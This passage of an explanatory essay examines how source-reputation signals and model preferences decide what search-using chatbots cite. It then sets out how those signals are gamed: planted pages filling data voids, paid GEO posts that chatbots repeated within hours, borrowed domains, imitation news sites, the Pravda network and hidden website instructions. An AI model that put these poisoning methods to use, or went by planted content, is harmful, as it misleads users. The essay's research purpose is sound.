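Most of the slant came from the outlets' names. It shrank when Dai and colleagues removed the names and almost completely reversed when they swapped them between articles. GPT-4o identified an outlet's leaning from its name 99.8% of the time, but an article's leaning from its text only 63.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Six ordinary search rankers given the same articles scored between −2.8 and 1.6. In this experiment, the consistent slant appeared when a language model chose what to cite, a step that would come after any ranking.

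Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with articles about 3,855 events, in a test that also included a centrist option. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers put those outlets' names on right-leaning articles, the models still selected those articles.

Dai and colleagues told the models to keep their answers and citations unbiased and, in another version, to analyze each article's political bias first. The left-leaning slant grew in nearly all cases. The researchers also rejected hiding outlets' names, because a name helps a model distinguish established journalism from an unverified source.

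Neither study separated an outlet's politics from its reputation for accuracy. A model could favour a left-leaning newspaper because its training text described the newspaper as reliable, not because of the newspaper's politics. Neither explanation would show whether the model ranks sources well.

### Author labels, dates and convincing detail

Even a label unrelated to expertise can change what a model cites. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) labelled documents as written by a human or an AI. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral on 500 questions from each of two collections. Only one document per question contained the answer. All three models cited that document more accurately when it was labelled human and the others AI than when the labels were reversed.

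The effect did not depend on who had written the text. In one test, an AI had rewritten the useful documents and humans had written the rest. GPT-4's citations were correct 60% of the time with truthful labels and 66% with the labels reversed. The bias also appeared when Abolghasemi and colleagues used identical text and changed only the labels. It was weaker in GPT-4 than in the two smaller models, and it had little effect on whether the answers themselves were correct.

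Dates and position can matter more than signs of trustworthiness. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) showed six models two versions of a product review that differed in one of 18 features, and recorded which version the model cited first in 252,000 trials. They replaced the brands and publishers with fictional names, so the results don't measure the effect of reputation, but they do show which other features influence what a model cites first. All three researchers work for Sprinklr, which has a commercial interest in how companies win citations.

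Four features were decisive for every model: staying on the topic, stating a price, appearing first in the list and having a recent date. Every model cited a review dated 2026 before one dated 2019 at least 93% of the time (odds of at least 14 to 1). Evidence for a review's claims also helped, though less consistently, and formatting hardly mattered. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) likewise found that models followed recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability. Although a recent date is good evidence about a price, it does little to settle questions such as whether water dilutes stomach acid.

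Position probably matters much less in real searches, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' study of ChatGPT. The two reviews in each of Vishwakarma and colleagues' trials were almost identical, so little could outweigh their order.

A source can also gain influence by sounding rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Pradhan and Goley of Amazon gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity. A lone dissenter had little influence when it only stated an estimate, but a great deal when it described a plausible method. Adding valid statistics increased its influence further, and adding impossible ones, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample, had about 74% as much effect.

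The models could usually spot such errors when they examined the claim alone. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the impossible margin of error every time, but questioned it in only 15% of its reasoning about the full conversation. Prompts to check the statistics made some models more suspicious of impossible figures, but also of valid ones. Irrelevant jargon had little effect. Sabherwal's account of enzymes and stomach acid is relevant to the subject, which might make it more persuasive to a model than jargon from another field.

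### What newer closed models do with a source's record

The latest closed models, which only their developers can run or modify directly, differ greatly in how much they rely on a source's track record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on fictional scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had been right more often in the past. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim it supported. They then swapped the records, and also varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence.

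| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice when the records swapped | Change due to independence of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

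Almost all these models could identify which source had been more reliable, but some hardly used that information when choosing between sources. GPT-6 Sol always chose the source with the better record, while Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice. The scenarios had no single correct answer, so a larger change is not necessarily better. But independent evidence barely affected GPT-6 Sol's choices, which could be a weakness when several web pages repeat the same original.

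These habits can change when models are given an explicit principle for weighing evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave one to two Qwen models, and the models' choices became 39 and 47 points more sensitive to the sources' records. A specific rule may therefore work where a general request to be unbiased fails. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. They were particularly likely to follow information presented as the output of a lookup tool, which is how they usually receive search results.

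A stated record differs from a reputation absorbed in training, and there is much less evidence about reputation in the newest closed models. Song and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash with real websites, but only for shopping, hotels and academic papers. The experiments on news outlets used older closed models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-Mini. Schuster and colleagues used only open models, so they did not establish whether the newest closed models prefer government sources to newspapers or whether repetition reverses that preference.

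Source preferences have probably persisted as models improved. In Khan and colleagues' tests, larger models had stronger preferences than smaller ones, and Song and colleagues found stronger preferences in newer Qwen and Llama models than in older ones. The repetition effect is harder to predict, because a more capable model might be better at recognising copied text.

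## What values the signals carry, and whether that is an alignment question

A model that prefers government pages to personal accounts may get more answers right, but the preference also gives governments more influence over what people believe. Links, rater guidelines and domain ratings involve similar trade-offs. These are the basis of an argument that developers should treat reputation signals as part of alignment:

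1. When a model searches, its answer depends on what it reads.
2. Reputation signals help determine what it reads when pages disagree.
3. That choice rests partly on value judgements that facts do not settle.
4. So whoever sets the signals sets part of the model's behaviour, and aligning the model includes aligning the signals.

### What an able model can make up for

The argument applies only when a model searches, and some models answer most prompts without searching. When they do search, the pages they find matter a great deal, as Yao and colleagues' filtering experiment showed.

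A capable model might not need help from a ranker, because it could discount bad sources itself. The same experiment partly supports this, since the models scored the sources themselves. A stronger model might score them without being prompted, and could also compare each page with what it learned in training. But it can only discount pages it receives. If the search leaves out Mayo Clinic's page on drinking water with meals, the model can't recover the missing text by being sceptical of Sabherwal's column. It would have to search again or rely on its memory.

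A model also needs some basis for discounting a source. If it trusts institutions more than individuals, as most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested did, the value judgement has moved from the search company to the model's developer.

Much of what rankers do is uncontroversial, including filtering spam. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) describes spam filtering as a special case of censorship, aimed at pages that have no value to users and exist only to trick the search engine. The order of results also matters little when all the pages agree. The argument therefore applies only when serious pages conflict, and it is unclear how often that happens.

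### Why accuracy does not settle the order

Many errors, such as a wrong date of birth or an out-of-date price, are well described as problems of data quality. A sceptic could accept everything above and still describe the whole problem this way. On this view, a search engine that fails to put accurate pages first has a technical fault, which can be repaired without ethical judgement.

The difficulty is that a search engine usually has to estimate which pages are accurate, and it can make two kinds of mistake. It can promote a false page or bury a true one. Suppose a page has a probability p of being right, that showing it if it is wrong does harm a, and that hiding it if it is right does harm b. The expected harm is (1 − p)a from showing the page and pb from hiding it, so the engine should show it when:

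p > a/(a + b)

If showing a false page and hiding a true one are equally bad, the engine should show any page that is more likely right than wrong. If showing a false page is nine times as bad, it should show only pages with more than a 90% chance of being right. Two engineers could therefore agree that a page has a 70% chance of being right and still disagree about whether to show it. Better data would improve their estimate of that chance, but they would still have to decide how to weigh the harm of a false health claim against the harm of suppressing a true one. Real rankers reorder pages more often than they hide them, but the same trade-off affects how far a page should fall.

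People also disagree about what a search engine is for. Coghlan and colleagues, who work on ethics and information retrieval in Melbourne, describe four roles it could play, adapted from an account of how doctors can relate to patients. A query such as "why water with meals is bad" would get different results under each role.

A Customer Servant returns pages that match the query without guessing what the person wants. Old keyword search systems worked this way, and they would find Sabherwal's column easily. A Librarian uses evidence such as location and past clicks to try to work out what the person wants, but does not judge whether they should want it. Coghlan and colleagues think most web searches now follow the Librarian model.

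A Journalist also wants the reader to have a basic, balanced understanding, so it would show Mayo Clinic's page even though the query did not ask for it. In 2017 Bing began showing several perspectives on questions such as "is hot yoga good for you?" A Teacher goes further and may demote or remove pages that seem wrong or harmful. For example, an editor might decide that the local health authority must always come first for "covid cases today".

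Facts can help with this choice, for example by showing how often people believe false pages. But the roles also differ in how they weigh a person's freedom to choose what to read against protecting that person or others. Coghlan and colleagues apply the roles to the COVID-19 pandemic without saying which is best. They suggest that some chatbots with search already resemble the Teacher, because they answer directly and ignore much of the available information. Those chatbots can be poor teachers because they also make things up.

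### What each signal favours

The idea that ranking involves politics is older than Google's dominance. In *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000), Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued that search engines systematically exclude certain sites and types of site, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and give prominence to others. They worried that these biases would narrow what the web could do for society. According to *Searching Web Equality*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, the web then had an estimated 800 million pages, and each leading search engine indexed only a small part of it. *The Politics of Search* (2010), a retrospective on the Google Research website, credits Introna and Nissenbaum with introducing scholars to the political side of search engine development.

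Introna and Nissenbaum's distinction between design and accident also applies to today's signals. Google wrote its rater guidelines deliberately, and Coghlan and colleagues point out that such guidelines build in biases "by design". Perhaps nobody chose the preferences that models acquire in training.

| Signal | What it favours | Judgement behind it | Who can lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Old, large and much-discussed sites | Attention from established sites is evidence of worth | New sites and neglected subjects |
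| Rater guidelines | Expert consensus on serious topics | Deferring to organised expertise is safer than judging each case | Dissenting experts and traditional medicine |
| Domain ratings | Professional newsroom norms, such as corrections and named authors | Good procedures are evidence of honest reporting | Outlets that are unable to follow those procedures |
| Model preferences | Governments and newspapers | Institutions deserve more trust than individuals | Witnesses and independent specialists |

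All four judgements are defensible, and researchers can test part of each one. For example, they could check whether outlets that publish corrections make fewer errors. That test would not show how many good sources a search company should be willing to lose because they have no corrections page. Critics can at least dispute the reasons stated in written guidelines, whereas a preference that emerged from training comes with no stated reason.

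### Whether links entrench popular sites

Link ranking favours established sites and might also make them steadily more dominant, an effect that critics called "googlearchy". In the suspected cycle, someone writing a new page searches for related material, finds a popular page near the top of the results and links to it. The extra link raises the popular page's ranking, so the next writer is even more likely to find it, while new pages go unseen. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, a 2005 paper, proposed countering this by ranking results partly at random.

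Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, first worked out how strong this effect should be. If people only followed links at random, a page's traffic would be roughly proportional to the number of links pointing to it. Search should make the difference steeper, for two reasons. A page's rank improves with its PageRank raised to a power of about 1.1, and clicks fall with rank raised to a power of about 1.63. In data from the search engine AltaVista, for example, the second page of results got about a third as many clicks as the first. Together these give:

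traffic ∝ links^(1.1 × 1.63) ≈ links^1.8

A page with ten times as many links as another should therefore get about 63 times as many visits.

The researchers then compared links and traffic for 28,164 websites, most of them chosen at random. Traffic grew more slowly than the number of links, the opposite of what they had expected. A site with ten times as many links typically got less than ten times as many visits. The pattern was the same when they collected the data again two months later.

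Fortunato and colleagues argue that this happens because most searches match only a tiny part of the web. Suppose each query matches one page in 1,000, chosen at random, and PageRank determines the order. If the 500th most popular page matches, it comes first whenever none of the 499 pages above it does, which happens about 61% of the time. Specific queries therefore give less popular pages a good chance of reaching the top. When the researchers simulated 4.5 million searches with a realistic mix of broad and specific queries, the results closely resembled the real traffic.

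This is good evidence against the simple version of the cycle, but it does not show that link ranking is fair. The researchers compared search with random link-following, which already favours popular pages heavily. Their traffic figures included visits that did not come from a search. They also measured many sites at about the same time, but finding out whether new sites caught up would have required following them for years. The simulation assumed that popular pages were no more likely than others to match a query.

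Chatbots could shift the balance between well-known and obscure pages in either direction. A model that writes long, specific queries would help obscure pages, for the reason Fortunato and colleagues gave. But in their data, people chose what to click, and a chatbot's tendency to choose well-known sources could cancel out that advantage.

### Five hard cases

A denier's page came first for the query "did the Holocaust occur", and Google changed its systems so that reliable pages would rank above it. This looks like purely a fix for data quality, since the Holocaust happened. But in an interview filed by the U.S. Department of Justice, Pandu Nayak contrasted this query with "Michael Jordan" to show that search engines need a nuanced approach to the diversity of results.

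In Nayak's first example, varied results help because several well-known people are called Michael Jordan. In his second, varied answers about whether the Holocaust occurred would include a falsehood. A historian of denial might still need the denier's page, and a strict Librarian would supply it. Coghlan and colleagues note that a teacher may discourage students from reading such material both because it is false and because it could corrupt them morally. Demoting the page is an easy decision because almost everyone shares the values behind it. Most health and political questions fall somewhere between these two examples.

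The opposite problem arises when an expert is right before the consensus changes. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was responsible, and won the 2005 Nobel Prize in Medicine for the discovery. A rater applying today's Google guidelines in 1984 would have had good reason to mark down a web page that made their case, because it contradicted expert consensus on a medical topic. The page might have done better in a ranking based on links, since PageRank counts a link from a critic as much as one from a supporter.

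Most people who reject a medical consensus are wrong, so favouring the consensus will usually give better answers. When a dissenter is right, though, it harms them and the patients who have to wait longer for the correct treatment. A ranker can only move a dissenting page up or down, but a model that received the page could describe its theory as a minority view and explain the evidence, which would reduce the harm if the page turned out to be wrong. This is a reason to let some dissent through to the model, even if the ranker puts it well below the consensus.

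Suppose a new government orders its health agency to rewrite a page on vaccine safety against its scientists' advice. Links made over many years still point to the site, so its PageRank hardly changes. Google's largely static site quality score might also be slow to respond. A model that prefers government sources would trust the page as before, and one that prefers recent dates might trust it more. Gyöngyi and colleagues chose government bodies as TrustRank seeds partly because they expected such sites to remain good, and that assumption fails in this case.

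Human reviewers can respond to a changed page faster than link-based signals can. NewsGuard can revise a site's score, and Google's raters can mark down a government page. But somebody first has to decide that the change was political rather than a legitimate correction. If a search company decides this, a private business is overruling an elected government on public health, but if it does nothing, the government benefits from a reputation that earlier scientists earned. Comparing the page with those of medical bodies in other countries would be a sensible check, if the search returns them.

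A newspaper published in Faroese, which has fewer than 100,000 speakers, might be the only outlet to report on a local fishing dispute. Few websites exist in Faroese, so few can link to the newspaper, and an American rating organisation may never have reviewed it. Fortunato and colleagues' result suggests that links would hardly matter for a Faroese query that names the harbour, because so few pages would match. The newspaper loses that advantage if the model searches only in English, as ChatGPT often did for Jiang and colleagues' Chinese questions.

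The model's own preferences could help or hurt the newspaper. Schuster and colleagues found that most models slightly preferred newspapers from the same place as the person or thing in question, which could partly offset their preference for newspapers with larger circulations. But the experiment was in English and used invented titles based on the names of American newspapers, so it is weak evidence about how models treat a Faroese newspaper.

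An anonymous witness to police violence may have excellent evidence but no reputation. Readers usually have good reason to prefer named sources, because people who sign their names face consequences if they are caught lying, but this witness might be punished for telling the truth. A model with the preferences that Schuster and colleagues measured would also discount the testimony.

NewsGuard's criteria are less strict for an outlet that has to protect its staff. An outlet that hid its owners, editors and writers could still score 82.5 out of 100. The witness therefore does best by finding a newspaper that will check the story and publish it under the newspaper's name. This protects readers from invented testimony, but it also makes witnesses whom no newspaper will listen to unlikely to reach the model.

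### Whether "alignment" is the right word

Even if the signals involve values, calling this an alignment problem may be a mistake. Alignment usually concerns what an AI system is trying to do. A librarian who works honestly with a poor collection does not have bad goals, and the remedy is to buy better books. A definition of alignment that covered everything affecting an answer would be too broad, since it would include the user's spelling and internet connection.

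OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, partly supports this objection. It lists an incorrect medication dose as an "execution error", separate from "misaligned goals". Repeating a wrong dose from a trusted website would presumably also be an execution error. But OpenAI's examples of misaligned goals include a model that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. So by OpenAI's account, a web page can cause misalignment if it changes what the model is trying to do.

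The objection is weaker when a signal affects many users in the same way. A developer could train a model to side with government health advice, or buy a search service that always puts such advice first. Many users would get the same answers either way. If the first decision is about alignment, it would be odd to exclude the second just because it happens outside the model.

A developer can replace a search service without retraining the model, while a model with bad goals takes them into every task. This is a good reason to keep a separate term for the model's own goals, but the whole system, including its search results, still needs to be tested to see whether it behaves as users would want on reflection. The label "alignment" matters mainly if it determines who does that testing. A safety team that tests models only with search switched off would miss problems caused by the search results.

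No single party sets the signals. Millions of website owners create the links that PageRank uses, but none of them chooses the resulting order. Google decides how much the links count, and an AI developer decides whose search results to use, so each is responsible for part of the outcome.

### What developers tell their models about sources

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published principles on how their models should treat sources. For factual questions, OpenAI tells its models to use "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When a topic has several serious perspectives, the models should give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. Users and developers can change this default, but OpenAI says that third parties must not customise ChatGPT to bias it where people expect objectivity.

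Acceptance and evidence usually go together, but Marshall and Warren had evidence for their claim before it was widely accepted. The principle does not specify which should count for more when the two conflict, or what makes a source reliable. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a critique of the 2024 version on the forum LessWrong, raised the concern that popular opinion seemed to determine "attention and truth". The October 2025 wording gives evidence an explicit role, which answers part of that criticism. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the Model Spec again in August 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help with a question that assumes water is bad for digestion.

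Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". They also want its confidence to follow the evidence, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and want it to disagree with experts when it has good reason. These principles work better than a rule of deference in the cases of the altered government page and the early expert, but they are riskier if the model overestimates its own judgment. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on judgment instead of rules makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate.

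Both companies protect their models against commands in search results. OpenAI gives instructions in tool outputs no authority by default, and Anthropic tells Claude to treat them as information. This helps against a page containing a command to recommend a product, but not against one containing a false claim.

These principles apply after the search results arrive. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". If a search supplier has left out a viewpoint, the user will not see that viewpoint even if the model follows this rule. Askell and colleagues worry that Claude could have an outsized effect on society by nudging so many people towards its own views. A search supplier that serves several chatbots could have a similar effect even if none of the models nudged users towards its own views.

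The passages on sources do not specify which sites belong in the index, how much links should count or when a ranker should favour consensus over variety. OpenAI could answer those questions for the index it has been building. A developer that buys search results from another company has less control, but it can still change suppliers, filter or reorder the results, or have the model search again when an important source seems to be missing.

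## How reputation signals are manipulated

A reputation signal that brings visitors to a website also brings it money or influence, so people try to acquire the signal without earning it. As more unreliable sites acquire it, the signal becomes weaker evidence of reliability. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Let r be the share of pages that are reliable, a the share of reliable pages that have the signal, and b the share of unreliable pages that have it. The chance that a page with the signal is reliable is:

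P(reliable | signal) = ra/(ra + (1 − r)b)

Suppose half of all pages are reliable, and a reputation signal appears on 80% of those and 10% of the rest. A page with the signal then has an 89% chance of being reliable. If manipulation puts the signal on 60% of unreliable pages, the chance falls to 57%. Manipulators also add new pages, and if these triple the number of unreliable pages, the chance falls further to 31%, barely better than the 25% for a page picked at random.

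Search companies therefore have to keep revising their signals. Google drops some when changes on the web make them less effective, according to notes the U.S. Department of Justice filed from an interview with Pandu Nayak. It also avoids simply predicting what users will click on, partly because clicks are easy to manipulate.

### Manufactured standing

Link farms use empty pages to make a site appear reputable to search engines. The content farms that led Google to form its page quality team used cheap articles instead. According to Nayak, advertisers exploited Google's reliance on links by building large websites of useless content, which attracted visitors from search results and showed them ads. A site with thousands of pages can presumably supply many of the links itself.

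Content farms had to pay their writers, which limited how much they could publish. Hyung-Jin Kim recalled a rate of 50 cents an article, at which 10,000 articles would cost $5,000. A language model can write them for much less. According to the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, Kim said that people still complain most about page quality and that AI makes the problem worse.

Publishing more articles about a topic also seems to bring more citations from AI search tools, though with diminishing returns. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested this with six invented topics, publishing between one and 20 articles about each on the same popular Chinese website. Ten AI search tools cited the single article 24 times in total and the set of 20 articles 128 times. Each number of articles was tested on a different topic, so differences between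 the topics may explain some of the increase. But the result fits the repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues found in models.

### Borrowed standing

A manipulator can also take over a reputation that someone else built. When an organisation lets its domain name expire, other sites' links to it remain, and the next owner inherits them. Google has banned "expired domain abuse" since 2024. One of its examples is a former elementary school's website that now carries casino pages. Like a search ranker, a model could mistakenly credit the new site with the old site's reputation if it learned about the old site in training.

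Some businesses rent space on a reputable site. A newspaper might let another company publish coupon pages or loan reviews on its website, where they rank higher than they would on the company's own. This works partly because Google's quality score is largely site-wide, so a new page can benefit from its host's standing. Since 2024, Google has prohibited "site reputation abuse", which means publishing third-party content on a site mainly to exploit the site's established ranking. It later clarified that this is prohibited even if the host helps produce the content.

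Some news publishers depend on income from carrying commercial partners' content. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether Google unfairly demotes these publishers. The inquiry falls under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Google called it misguided and said that its policy on such content protects users from spam. Measuring accuracy would not settle this dispute, because the policy concerns why a page is on a site, and a demoted coupon page may list valid coupons.

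Manipulators often don't need to pay for space, because many of the sites that chatbots cite let anyone post. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search tools. Each tool's 20 most-cited domains received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations, and on average about 13 of those 20 let ordinary users publish. The researchers also tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms connected with frequently cited domains. On 15 of these platforms, they met only low or moderate obstacles to doing both.

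The researchers call this a gap between citation and governance. A website checks posts against its own rules, and an AI company decides separately whether to present them as evidence, so it may be that neither has checked whether a particular post is true.

To test how much the choice of site matters, the researchers wrote five pairs of closely matched articles about obscure places. They put one article of each pair on a site that AI search tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 articles before any tool cited one, and a self-hosted blog had 40 articles and no citations after a week. Five pairs are too few to show exactly how many articles on a rarely cited site match one on an often-cited site. They do suggest that source preferences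 keep out some easily made new sites, though the same preferences help anyone who can post on a favoured site.

Companies now sell promotion intended to influence AI answers, under the name generative engine optimization (GEO). Researchers paid one vendor $14 to publicise a scientific technique they had invented. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five websites. An hour later, Doubao, the chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. The vendor used accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses, so checking an account's age is weak protection against this kind of manipulation. A single purchase is not enough to establish how often such services work.

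Removing a planted page doesn't immediately remove its influence. In another experiment, the researchers deleted all their articles after 11 days. Doubao and several other tools still cited some of them over the next four days, probably from stored copies.

### Imitated standing

Some sites imitate a trusted type of source. NewsGuard tested seven chatbots with election questions involving 12 partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, one of these sites was the only source named in the text.

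Two of the sites covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media publishes *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind *The Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, a local news outlet, told readers that it had no connection with *The Alaska Independent*. A reader who saw only the names in a chatbot's answer could not have told which publication was which.

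ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in seven of 24 (29.2%). The overall rate is probably much higher than voters would encounter in everyday use, because NewsGuard chose questions that involved these sites. The near-total absence of political labels does not depend on that rate. An answer that cites a partisan site is not necessarily false. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

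Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so the difference is not good evidence that the chatbots favoured the left. Schuster and colleagues found a preference for newspapers in most models, and this preference probably helped both groups.

Propagandists can imitate research institutes in the same way. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes an Israeli-funded organisation that posed as an American think tank. Its website published about a hundred "reports" in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a named author. A researcher at the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, found that an advertising firm had created the site. The Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through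 subcontracts. A careful rater would have marked the site down for its pace of publication and missing authors.

Fake shops imitate a particular brand instead of a type of source. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a study by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and which regional websites they had. Some of the sites in the answers impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Perplexity showed these risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and 9% warned the user against it.

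Smaller brands were the most likely to lose out to risky sites, and questions about regional websites were among the most likely to return such sites. Both findings suggest that imitation works best when the real brand has few pages of its own on the subject. Scammers can take similar advantage when a brand stops trading. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that scammers created convincing copies of Russell & Bromley's website after the British shoe retailer ceased to be an independent business.

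### Questions on which few pages exist

Researchers call a subject with few or no good pages a data void. A manipulator who fills one does not have to outrank other pages. Landymore mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot dog eating champion. Nobody else had a reason to write about his hot dog eating, so other pages were unlikely to contradict the claim.

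*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* tested whether existing coverage protects against such manipulation. The researchers published articles about an invented concept, an opinion on a subject people already discussed, and a fictitious product. Each article contained distinctive details so that they could recognise its influence even in an answer that did not cite it.

| Planted topic | Tools that cited it within a week | Answers that cited it | Answers that repeated its details |
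|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages count only answers from the day a tool first cited the topic onward, so they leave out tools that never cited it. Over the whole week, 17.5% of all answers cited a planted article. The opinion probably did worse than the concept because it had to compete with existing pages. Nobody had written about the invented product either, but shopping questions also bring up real products.

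ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity, four of the eight tools that cited the invented concept, work mainly with the English-language web. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, wrote that other topics mostly failed. That fits the opinion and the product, but a follow-up experiment was more worrying. The researchers invented ten more topics, including places, foods and entertainment, and nine of them got at least one citation or had a detail repeated. One citation or repeated detail is a low bar when the researchers collected 210 answers per topic, but half of the ten tools still cited the typical topic.

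Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, investigated what a planted page needs to succeed. They give the example of a parent who asks whether a supplement is safe for a child, when every page about it comes from people promoting it. In their experiment, they published one page about each of 56 harmless fabrications, such as a claim that small aircraft at an airshow are always red. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page influenced the answer or appeared among its sources in 31% of cases.

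The result depended heavily on where the page was.

| Location of the planted page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain more than six years old, with existing links | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google for indexing | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody had submitted the pages that scored zero to a search engine, so the chatbots may never have had a chance to find them. The zeros are therefore probably not evidence that the chatbots judged the new sites and rejected them. The first two rows are a better test of reputation. Gemini was more than five times as likely to use a page on the old domain as one on a new site, while ChatGPT showed no such preference. This fits the evidence that Google's reputation signals reach Gemini more directly than ChatGPT. The comparison is approximate, because each location had only 15 to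 21 topics and the topics differed between locations.

Guerra and colleagues found no clear effect from the way the pages were written, the choice of chatbot or the tone of the question. Claims attached to recent events succeeded most often, and conspiracy theories least. Only 27% of the answers that cited or used a planted page expressed doubt about it. The share was 41% when the user sounded sceptical and 16% when the question was neutral.

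### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a language model for European languages, reports that the network had more than 190 websites when VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, exposed it in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The model's developers excluded the network's domains from their training data.

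According to the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (2025), the nonprofit American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's main purpose was probably to influence AI models instead of human readers. Through this tactic, known as "LLM grooming", articles could enter models' training data or be found by a chatbot when it searches the web. In early 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false stories from the network, and they repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

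*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) argues that a shortage of good pages explains the problem better than successful manipulation does. The researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from locations in Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% mentioned a Pravda site. Most of the answers that mentioned one warned that the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation, but a third presented the site among "conflicting reports".

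They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure questions and for counting some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim. But five of their 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report, so the choice of questions can explain only part of the difference in rates. They and NewsGuard also tested different chatbots and classified answers differently.

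| Study | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Repeating the false story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts on widely debunked and obscure claims | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | The same 13 prompts | Mentioning a Pravda site | 8% |
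| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2025 | 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages | Citing any source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |

The strongest evidence for Alyukov and colleagues' view is that mentions of Pravda sites varied with the kind of question asked. Three of their prompts concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers mentioned the network. Five concerned details so specific that hardly anyone except the network had written about them, and 20 of those 160 answers mentioned it. The remaining 14 mentions came from the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts. If the network's volume could overwhelm good journalism, some answers about the widely debunked claims should have mentioned it.

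The network may still be trying to influence chatbots. Anyone deliberately seeding the web would do best on subjects that other outlets ignore, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. The most likely explanation of both sets of results is that the network has the aim the American Sunlight Project suspects but succeeds mainly where better pages are missing. None of these studies separates what a chatbot learned in training from what it found by searching, so they are weak evidence about training data.

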